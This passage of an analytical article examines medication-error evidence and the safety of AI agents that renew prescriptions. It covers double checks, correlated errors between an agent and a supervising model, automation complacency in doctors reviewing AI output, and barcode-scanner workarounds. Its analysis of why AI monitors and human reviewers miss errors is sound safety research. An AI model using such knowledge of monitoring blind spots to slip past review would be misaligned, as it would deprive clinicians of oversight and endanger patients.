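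Doctors can also add drugs to treat the side effects of earlier ones, which is called a prescribing cascade. Lisinopril gives some people a dry cough, and a doctor who misses the connection might prescribe codeine for it. The codeine may then cause constipation, and another doctor may prescribe a laxative. The woman would now take seven medicines, with 21 possible pairs, when switching to a different blood pressure tablet might have been enough. An agent that checks whether each drug matches its stated reason would find nothing wrong with the lisinopril, the codeine or the laxative.

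### Does taking fewer medicines help?

Trials have not clearly shown that stopping some of a patient's extra medicines reduces harm. *Medication Errors in Primary Healthcare* summarises 30 randomised trials of professional and organisational changes in primary care. These changes had limited or uncertain effects on hospital admissions, emergency visits and deaths. In a separate study from the same review, however, pharmacists who checked prescriptions reduced the number of errors per patient.

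If most errors are harmless, we would expect errors to fall without a visible drop in harm. Drug-related admissions are also rare enough that a trial could easily miss a real benefit. These trials changed how practices reviewed and organised medicines, but did not directly test what happens when patients stop a drug.

Trials of more and less intensive treatment come closer to answering that question. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, describes the ACCORD trial, which randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard control of their blood sugar. The intensive group reached lower sugar levels, but its death rate was 22% higher, and the researchers stopped the trial after an average of three and a half years. A second large trial, ADVANCE, found no difference in deaths, although intensive treatment protected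 the kidneys. Using more medicine to lower a laboratory result can thus leave patients no better off, or worse off.

Scialli and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which patients who faithfully took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats had 2.9 times higher odds of dying than those who didn't, though the confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 8.11. An agent that makes sure a patient takes every prescribed dose increases the effect of bad prescriptions as well as good ones.

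Stopping a medicine can also be dangerous. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medication Regimens* (1990), a US government review of why older people don't take medicines as directed, warned that missing blood pressure tablets can raise blood pressure above its untreated level. An agent might usefully tell a doctor that the woman no longer seems to need a drug, but it would need much stronger evidence to stop one by itself.

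### A year of doses

Someone who takes ten doses a day takes 3,650 a year, so a low error rate per dose can still mean many errors. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 0.3% of errors could cause severe harm, the share Elliott and colleagues used for medicines given in hospital.

| Error rate per dose | Expected errors in a year | Chance of at least one error | Potentially severe errors |
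|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 292 | Practically certain | One every 14 months |
| 1 in 100 | 36.5 | Practically certain | One every 9 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 97% | One every 91 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 31% | One every 900 years |

The rate in the first row is close to the 8.4% that Barber and colleagues observed in English care homes. If each dose has a probability *p* of going wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a year of 3,650 doses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^3,650. An agent would need an error rate of about one in 363,000 doses to bring that chance down to 1%.

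Hardly anyone needs an agent that reliable for atorvastatin. At one error per 1,000 doses, the patient would have an error about every three months, and nearly all of these would cause no harm. But the 0.3% figure comes from a study of older psychiatric in-patients, and it reflects the kinds of mistakes their nurses made. An agent may forget fewer tablets than a nurse but misread orders more often, in which case a larger share of its errors would be severe.

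The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful, because software with a wrong setting repeats the same error at every dose. Suppose an agent sets up one patient in every 10,000 incorrectly and gets all 3,650 of that patient's doses wrong over a year. Its average error rate is still 1 in 10,000, even though the other 9,999 patients have no errors.

### The harm from medicines not taken

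The main argument for accepting some errors from an agent is that missing medicines already harms people. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, report that Americans never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. Advocates of better adherence often say this kills 125,000 Americans a year. The Utah office used that figure in its May 2026 memorandum to argue that any safety analysis of AI renewals should also count the harm that easier access could prevent.

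The 125,000 figure is much older than the source the Utah office cited for it, *Adherence and health care costs* (Iuga and McGuire, 2014), which is a review of other people's research. Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company to improve adherence, tried to find the original source in 2009 and described the search in KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022). She followed citations from paper to paper until she reached a report on death statistics by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did not contain the figure. American death certificates don't allow missed medication as a cause of death, so the report could hardly have included it. Firlik still used the figure in her presentation to investors, partly because her competitors used it, but later dropped it.

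The figure of 125,000 deaths appeared in print well before the report Firlik found. The HHS Office of Inspector General used it in 1990, citing a March 1988 article by Peter Lamy in *The Maryland Pharmacist*. In that version, the deaths resulted from poor adherence to treatment for cardiovascular disease alone. The inspector general gave no calculation and wrote only that "it has been estimated".

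Later writers dropped the restriction to heart disease. *Noncompliance may cause death or injury*, an undated article by Stuart in a Utah newspaper, quotes a patient-education council as saying that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. HCPLive's *Why getting patients to take cardiac medications is a challenge* reports that some cardiologists still apply the number only to cardiovascular disease. AJMC (2026) repeated the number in May for nonadherence in general. A real death toll is very unlikely to have stayed at exactly 125,000 since 1988, when the first statin had only just reached American pharmacies, and it could not be the same for heart drugs as for all drugs together.

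The figure of 125,000 deaths is therefore too poorly supported to serve as a baseline from which to subtract the deaths an agent is expected to cause. The true toll could still be large. Firlik herself suspects that 125,000 is too low if one counts deaths to which missed medicines merely contribute. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* uses a model to estimate that poor adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes causes 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease alone, about 8% of all American deaths from the disease. The result depends heavily on how common poor adherence is assumed to be, but readers can examine the model's assumptions. For Europe, *Medication non-adherence as a driver of pharmaceutical waste* cites an OECD estimate of 200,000 deaths a year.

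Estimates of this kind can easily exaggerate what better adherence would achieve, because people who take their tablets reliably also tend to look after themselves in other ways. Scialli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight trials in which patients who took a placebo faithfully had 44% lower mortality than those who didn't. The placebo contained no drug, so the difference must have come from the patients. In a study that only compares adherent with non-adherent patients, some of that benefit would appear to come from the tablets.

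Better adherence can even be dangerous when a doctor has set the dose using false information. Suppose the woman takes her lisinopril only every other day and doesn't say so. Her blood pressure stays high, and her doctor doubles the dose. An agent then takes over and makes sure she never misses a tablet. She suddenly gets four times as much lisinopril as before, and she may faint and break a hip. The agent would have made no error by the usual definition. To prevent this kind of harm, it would need to find out how much she had really been taking before it took over.

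How many deaths an agent could prevent also depends on why people miss their medicines. Scialli and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which devices to help people remember their tablets did no better than no device. Doctronic's renewals are for a different group, patients whose prescriptions run out before they can see a doctor. None of the death estimates separates these patients from people who forget, can't afford the drug or have decided to stop.

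## Does a second check catch the mistake?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check drugs such as insulin before a patient receives them. Developers of medical AI agents use the same idea when they have a doctor approve each order or a second model review it. In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, calculates that if the first step goes wrong 10% of the time and an independent check catches 95% of those errors, an error gets through in only 0.5% of cases.

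### Shared blind spots

ISMP multiplies the 10% error rate by the checker's 5% miss rate. This works only if the checker is as likely to catch the first person's mistakes as any others. Suppose half of those mistakes come from something that fools both people, such as two strengths of methotrexate in near-identical boxes. The checker misses all of these, which affect 5% of doses, and 5% of the remaining mistakes, which adds 0.25%. That leaves 5.25% of doses wrong, or about one in 19, so the check catches less than half of the errors.

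| Share of the first person's errors that also fool the checker | Doses still wrong after the check |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| 10% | 1.45% (1 in 69) |
| 50% | 5.25% (1 in 19) |
| All | 10% (1 in 10) |

With an overlap of 10%, almost three times as many errors get through as with no overlap. A more careful checker doesn't solve the problem. At an overlap of 50%, a checker who caught every error outside the overlap would lower the rate of missed errors only from 5.25% to 5%.

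ISMP recognises this limit. A colleague will rarely repeat a random slip, such as a miscalculated dose, but a confusing label can mislead both people even if they check separately. The first person can also influence the second. If a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to confirm, the check is primed, because the colleague now expects to see five units. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought it essential that the checks be independent, and three-quarters preferred to do them together.

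The 95% is also a best case. It comes from two studies of pharmacy work, while ISMP's figure for errors in anaesthesia is 58%. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes a simulation in which ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps. They caught three of 20 patient-identity errors with an old checklist and 16 of 20 with a new one that included a specific instruction to check identity, but they were no better at catching pump-programming errors. Doctors may likewise catch more mistakes when a screen prompts them to confirm the patient's latest kidney result than when it has only an "approve" button.

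### Nurses checking nurses

Alsulami and colleagues found only one controlled trial on real wards, from an Australian unit for older patients. Nurses working alone made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses, and nurses working in pairs made 2.12. That is a reduction of 29%, far below 95%. The second nurse added 17.1 hours of work per 1,000 doses, so the unit spent about 20 nurse-hours to prevent each recorded error. The true figure may be much lower, because the unit probably missed most of its errors. Its recorded error rate was 0.3%, while observers usually find 10%.

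In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. They rated only three studies as good. One of these found a significant reduction in errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

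Johanna Westbrook, one of the reviewers, also led a study that observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a Sydney children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses performed one for only 36. For more than nine in ten, they did a primed check instead, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second. Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* (2020) reports 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are high partly because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. In both groups, 11% to 13% of the errors were potentially moderate or serious.

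Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Only 231 of the doses that required a double check went without a complete one, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit. It also couldn't test independent checks, because nurses hardly ever did them.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, compared the two methods. Researchers ran 41 simulated sessions, each with two nurses from a children's hospital, and planted errors among the medicines. Every nurse worked under both systems. They caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. If each nurse in a pair had an independent 66.3% chance of spotting an error, together they would have caught 88.6%, so the actual gain was about half of that.

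The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses seem to have relied on the colleague who would check after them, since they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. Double checks also added about five minutes for each set of medicines. The researchers concluded that independent checks may be unsuitable as a universal rule and that hospitals might do better to improve single checks. There were 640 chances to catch an error in the trial's 1,160 doses, so the nurses had more reason to stay alert than on an ordinary ward round.

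ISMP still defends double checks for a few high-risk tasks. In its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, it points out that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double checks. If double checks made no difference, seven unbiased studies would all favour them only once in 128 times. But most of the seven were of poor or fair quality, and some relied on staff to report their own errors, so a shared bias could explain the pattern.

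The Sydney data give ISMP some support. When the policy made double-checking optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. However, those nurses may have been more careful in other ways, and the optional checks were mostly for lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins. ISMP wants double checks for drugs like intravenous insulin and chemotherapy, and nobody has shown clearly that they work for those drugs. For confirming the patient, drug and dose, ISMP considers a barcode scanner more reliable than a second nurse.

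### Doctors checking an AI

A doctor who approves an agent's order is usually doing a primed check, because the agent's answer is already on the screen. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested how well doctors resist wrong answers from AI. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

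In three of the six cases, the researchers planted serious errors in the AI advice given to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The gap was probably larger on the three altered cases, since the average also includes the three cases where the advice wasn't altered. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial how many of the altered cases the doctors would have solved by themselves.

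A doctor checking an agent's renewals is doing something similar to approving a drafted message. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. If doctors did equally badly with renewals, their review would reduce an agent's error rate from 3% to 2%.

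Doctors can still do better with an AI than without one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

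In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused this difference, because a wrong answer that appears well supported may also be more plausible. Still, a doctor shouldn't treat a guideline cited beside each renewal as proof that the agent has applied it correctly.

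Reviewers catch far more when they have something reliable to compare a draft against. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a dictated note can compare it with what the doctor said, but a doctor checking a renewal may have only the record that the agent used. If that record omits the ibuprofen that the 74-year-old woman bought for her knee, both the doctor and the agent will miss the danger. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

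One remedy is to have the doctor decide before seeing the agent's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But many doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a correct answer they had already committed to. Deciding first helps only if the clinic investigates when the doctor and the agent disagree. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends sending such cases to a second clinician who has not seen either answer.

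An AI can also be primed by the opinion it is checking. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which an AI gave its opinion either before or after a clinician. The AI's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), so a primed second opinion can still be useful. But when the AI has been primed, its agreement with the clinician is much weaker evidence that both are right.

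In a fully independent review, a doctor works out each renewal before seeing the agent's decision, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Clinics could do this for a random sample or for a few high-risk medicines, but probably not for every lisinopril renewal.

### A second model as the checker

A second AI model can review every order cheaply. ARPA-H's heart-care programme includes a separate agent to supervise the one that treats patients. How much safety such a supervisor adds depends on how often both agents make the same mistake.

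Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained that even programs with different designs can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

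Language models share many errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but a second accurate model may be less likely to catch them.

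Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers will both accept something false. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one checker is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 0.5% of the time, which matches ISMP's result. If the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong 2.5% of the time, five times as often. That rate can't exceed 5%, because they can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate checker is.

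Choosing a checker from another developer helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly. These models made many errors, so they would often have been wrong together even without correlation. At error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula suggests that the same drop in correlation would cut joint errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, which is useful but still more than four times the rate for independent checkers.

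Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was only about as useful as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

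Mathematics problems leave less room for interpretation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. A developer who tests an agent and its supervisor against other models only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often the whole group will fail at once.

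The medical evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst and found correlations generally below 0.4. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), the 12 models rarely all passed or all failed the same test question. Medical models therefore do catch some of each other's mistakes. But in the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation just below 0.4 would still make joint errors about six times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Neither study tested prescription renewals.

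A doctor may be a better second check on a model than another model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues (2025) on 2,133 written cases, in which models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from those of other models. They suggest that each hospital test this on its own cases by recording the doctor's unaided decision and the model's separately, then counting how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, no hospital has published such a count.

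Giving the checker different information may help more than using a different model. If a pharmacy record still lists a drug that a hospital has stopped, two excellent models that read the same record will both renew it. A checker that also read the hospital's discharge letter, or asked the patient what she was taking, might catch the error.

### Why people watch less closely as the agent improves

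A doctor who reviews 50 of an agent's renewals a day will see two or three errors daily if 5% are wrong, which gives her good reason to keep reading. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see one about every four weeks, and if one in 10,000 is wrong, about one a year. At that lowest rate, and at a minute per renewal, she would review for about 167 hours per error. If she missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did, she would need about 500 hours to catch one.

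She also gets almost no feedback. On nearly every day of the year, reading carefully leads to the same result as clicking "approve" 50 times without reading. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained it by how people divide their attention, since they watch an automated process less when other tasks compete for their time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that they found it in experts as well as novices and that it is hard to train away. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had 20 hours of AI training, which did not protect them from wrong advice either.

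A second reviewer may not restore the lost attention. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people monitored the automated decisions of a simulated chemical plant. Each person checked fewer decisions when working with a partner. In one experiment, two people together checked no more decisions than one person did alone.

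Alerts can have a similar effect. Some hospitals use AI systems to select which prescriptions a pharmacist should examine. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on these systems, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. The pharmacist would then be least attentive to the errors the AI missed.

People lose skill as well as attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that reliable automation leaves people only the rare, difficult cases and takes away the routine practice that would prepare them. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a decline in skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. A doctor who hasn't worked through a prescription renewal herself for two years may be slower to notice that a dose no longer suits the patient's kidneys.

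A better agent can still make patients safer overall, even if the doctor checking it becomes less watchful. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and a watchful doctor catches 80% of its errors, errors reach patients in 1% of cases. If a better agent is wrong 0.1% of the time and a bored doctor catches only 10% of its errors, the figure falls to 0.09%. The danger comes when the agent gets worse. If a faulty update raises its error rate back to 5% and the doctor still catches only 10%, errors reach patients in 4.5% of cases, more than four times the rate with the first agent and the watchful doctor.

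Something similar could happen to the 74-year-old woman. She has filled her own pillbox for years, so she would probably notice a methotrexate tablet in the Tuesday compartment. After an agent has organised her medicines for a year without a mistake, she may swallow whatever is in the compartment, and her daughter may have given up the Sunday check. Handing the work to the agent would then have removed two people who might have caught its errors.

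Clinics can at least measure how closely their reviewers are looking. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes making computer security operators review regular samples of the decisions that software has handled, but does not test whether this keeps them alert. A clinic could go further by planting deliberately wrong renewals in the doctor's queue and blocking them from reaching the pharmacy. Ten a month for a year would be enough to estimate the share of errors she catches to within about nine percentage points, and would give her a reason to keep reading.

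## What did barcode checks achieve?

Before giving a dose, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and software compares both with the order. The scanner checks less than a second nurse would, but its result doesn't depend on what a colleague has just said is in the syringe. In the main study of this method, errors other than mistimed doses fell by 41%. Hospitals have also used scanners long enough to show how a good safety tool can fail in everyday use.

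### What the scanner compares

Suppose the 74-year-old woman is in hospital. A nurse scans her wristband, which opens the electronic list of medicines she is due. The nurse then scans a packet, and the software looks for an order with the same drug, strength and form that is due at about that time. If it finds one, it records the dose. If not, it shows a warning, and the nurse either stops there or overrides the warning. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, point out that these checks can prevent errors only if the nurse completes every scan before giving the medicine and deals with one patient at a time.

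| What goes wrong | Does the scan catch it? |
|---|---|
| The nurse brings another patient's tablets | Yes, unless both patients are due the same ones |
| The packet holds the wrong strength of apixaban | Yes |
| The nurse brings the evening dose at noon | Yes, if the hospital has set a time window |
| The nurse forgets the dose | No, though the electronic record may show it as overdue |
| The nurse gives an injection too fast | No |
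| The doctor ordered methotrexate daily instead of weekly | No, because the tablet matches the order |
| The woman no longer needs the drug | No, for the same reason |

The last two rows matter most for an AI agent that renews prescriptions, because the agent's output is an order. Barcode verification helps to ensure that the right patient gets the ordered drug, but the scanner treats every order as correct. It will not catch the error if the agent renews a drug that it should have stopped.

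### The Boston study

Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied a Boston teaching hospital while it was introducing barcode scanners together with an electronic medication record. Research nurses watched staff nurses give 14,041 doses, on units with and without the new system. Errors unrelated to timing occurred in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it. Potential adverse drug events, meaning errors that could have injured someone, fell from 3.1% to 1.6% when those due to timing were excluded. Timing errors fell by 27.3%, but the rate of those that could have injured someone did not change significantly.

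The researchers also reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders and found transcription errors in 6.1% of those on units without the system and in none on units with it. Scanning contributed little to this difference, which arose because staff using the system no longer had to copy orders onto paper. The electronic record also reminded nurses which doses were due, which may have prevented some missed doses. Because the hospital introduced the record and the scanners together, it is unclear how much of the 41% reduction came from the scanners.

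Even with the system, about one dose in 15 was wrong and one in 63 could have injured the patient. *Use of Bar-Code Technology to Reduce Drug Administration Errors* (Wang, 2011) reports that nurses skipped the scan for 20% of doses on the units that had scanners, which partly explains the remaining errors. If the unscanned doses went wrong as often as doses did before the system, the error rate for scanned doses was about 5.6%. Scanning every dose would then have cut errors by about half rather than the actual 41%, still leaving many errors.

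The other limits Wang lists are that the study covered only one hospital, which already had electronic prescribing and barcode checks in its pharmacy, and that the nurses knew they were being watched. The researchers estimated that the system could prevent about 95,000 potential adverse drug events a year there, but they did not count actual injuries.

The two error rates give very different targets for an AI agent. An agent that managed a ward's medicines with an 8% error rate would look clearly better than nurses without scanners but would be worse than nurses with them. A hospital that could buy either scanners or the agent should compare the agent with nurses using the best tool available, even if many of its wards still work without it.

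### What later studies add

*Scanning medication administration systems* (Raban, Gates and Westbrook, 2021) reviewed 11 studies for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care. Most reported fewer errors, but none was a randomised trial, and eight compared a hospital before and after scanning was introduced, with no control group. Unlike the Boston study, three of the 11 tested scanning without a new electronic record. In one of these, from an intensive care unit, errors fell by 56%, but most of the fall was in timing errors, according to *Bar code medication administration systems* (Baysari, Lehnbom and Westbrook, 2013).

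The benefit also varies from ward to ward. In one controlled study in Raban and colleagues' review, non-timing errors fell by 54% on one ward but did not change significantly on another. The researchers attributed this to differences in how nurses on the two wards gave medicines.

Only one of the 11 studies measured injuries. In a neonatal intensive care unit, preventable adverse drug events fell from 0.86 to 0.43 per 1,000 doses, mostly because staff omitted fewer doses. The rate did not change at beds without the barcode system. Recorded medication errors rose, however. The system logged the exact time of each dose, and staff found more than twice as many timing errors as before. An AI agent that keeps a precise log could likewise appear to make more errors than the people it replaced while injuring fewer patients.

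Other reviews mostly agree that scanning helps. *Impact of interventions designed to reduce medication administration errors in hospitals* (2014), a review of controlled trials, reports a 29% reduction in errors when scanning was combined with electronic records (95% confidence interval 5% to 47%). *The effects of bar-coding technology on medication errors* (Hutton, Ding and Wellman, 2021) found a reduction in errors in every study it included. A newer meta-analysis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025), found 30% lower odds of an error, but it pooled scanners with training programmes and other measures, so it gives no separate figure for scanning.

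Most of this research is American, and packaging may explain part of the effect. American hospitals usually supply each dose in its own barcoded packet. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* that nurses in the UK often take tablets from a full box. Scanning the box confirms the drug and strength but not how many tablets the nurse has put in the cup. Tan and colleagues looked for studies from hospitals without single-dose packets and found four. Three gave weak or moderate evidence that scanning reduces some kinds of error, and the fourth gave weak evidence that it increases timing errors. Mahmoud and colleagues planned to observe 1,200 doses in each of three English hospital groups, which would be a much better test.

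### Scanning in the pharmacy

Scanners have done best in the pharmacy. *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) reports inspections of 115,164 doses at the same Boston hospital before its pharmacy introduced barcodes and 253,984 afterwards. Errors that a scanner could catch, such as the wrong drug or strength, fell from 0.37% of doses to 0.06%. All other errors, such as the wrong quantity or a missing warning label, stayed at 0.51%.

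The pharmacy used the scanners in three ways, and the results differed sharply.

| How staff worked | Errors a scanner could catch | Potential adverse drug events from those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched medicines by hand and scanned every dose | Down 96% | Down 97% |
| Scanned when stocking a storage machine, which then directed them to the right compartment, and scanned one dose per batch when retrieving | Down 93% | Down 86% |
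| Stocked and fetched by hand, and scanned one dose per batch | Down 60% | Up 2.4-fold |

In the third process, a batch containing wrong vials could pass if the one checked was correct. Several of the resulting errors could have been fatal, including some with heparin, an anticoagulant, and dopamine, which supports the heart and blood pressure. The rate of potentially harmful errors rose from 0.068% to 0.16% of doses. Since one mistake in stocking a shelf can affect many doses, a few such mistakes might account for much of the rise. Even so, a clinic that checks one of an agent's renewals and approves the next 50 without checking them would be taking a similar risk.

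The study had weaknesses. The pharmacy reorganised its whole dispensing process at the same time, and the inspectors knew the study's purpose. But the reductions of 93% to 96% are far larger than any seen at the bedside. A pharmacy technician works in one place with stock the pharmacy has labelled itself, whereas a nurse may have to scan a sleeping patient's wrist in the dark.

### How nurses get round the scanner

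Scanners have also produced impressive results in tests outside real wards. Baysari and colleagues describe a simulation in which 39% of nurses gave medicines to the wrong patient when they checked by hand, compared with 8% when they used a scanner. But nurses on a real ward can decide not to use the scanner.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues spent three years studying how staff at five American hospitals used barcode scanners. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008) lists 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses put copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, in supply rooms and on their own belt rings, so they could scan a barcode without going near the patient. They carried already scanned medicines for several patients at once. Some took tablets out of their packets and stuck the barcodes to their sleeves to scan in one go. When a dose needed several packets, some scanned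 the same packet repeatedly, so the scanner would not detect if another packet was a different strength.

The nurses often had good reasons for working around the barcode checks. Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes, including wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dead batteries, and computer carts too big for the room. If the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg order, the scanner might accept only a single 40 mg tablet. In one month's records from four of the hospitals, nurses documented 10.3% of doses without a confirming scan of the medicine.

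Workarounds were still common years later. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues observed 5,793 medication administrations in four Dutch hospitals. Nurses used at least one workaround in nearly two-thirds of them, and the odds of an error were three times as high when they did (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 3.8). The workarounds may not have caused all the extra errors, since a nurse who is short of time may both skip the scan and forget a tablet. Omissions made up 78% of the errors. In Norway, nurses didn't follow scanning policy in more than half of observations, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021).

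*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (Man, Blandford and colleagues, 2025) analysed 613,868 administrations on five wards during the first 16 months of scanning. The share of medicines scanned ranged from 5.6% on one ward to 67% on another, and scanning became less common over time. Staff interviewed for *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, published in January 2026, reported a similar return to old habits after a few months. Some clinicians in that study scanned items after using them, when a warning could no longer help.

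These rates largely determine how much protection the scanner gives. Suppose it catches 95% of wrong-drug errors when a nurse scans properly. If errors are equally common among scanned and unscanned doses, it would catch about 64% of them on Man and colleagues' best ward and 5% on their worst. The true figures are probably lower, since nurses may skip the scan when mistakes are more likely. Computer records can also overstate proper use, because scanning a barcode on a doorjamb looks the same in the log as scanning a wristband.

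Like the scanner's 95%, an AI agent's test score describes how well the agent does when the information is correct and people follow its instructions. If an agent asks the woman for a blood pressure reading before it renews her lisinopril, she may type in last month's because the cuff is upstairs. The agent would then approve the renewal because the number looks fine. A trial with actors or written cases would not show how often patients do this.

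Sometimes the barcodes themselves are the problem. GS1 UK, which sets British barcode standards, surveyed hospital pharmacies in spring 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Barcode issues disrupting pharmacy work at more than half of NHS trusts* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents had received medicines without barcodes in the previous month. Only 25% scanned medicines when dispensing them, according to Chemist+Druggist's *‘Increasingly inconsistent' barcode issues impacting on secondary care provision*. GS1 UK's *The impact of missing and inaccurate barcodes on NHS pharmacy services* reports that one pharmacy computer system found no matching product for 38% of the 23,752 barcodes scanned between January and May. GS1 has an interest in showing that barcodes need attention, but a failure rate anywhere near 38% would lead many staff to use workarounds.

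### Why nurses dismiss the warnings

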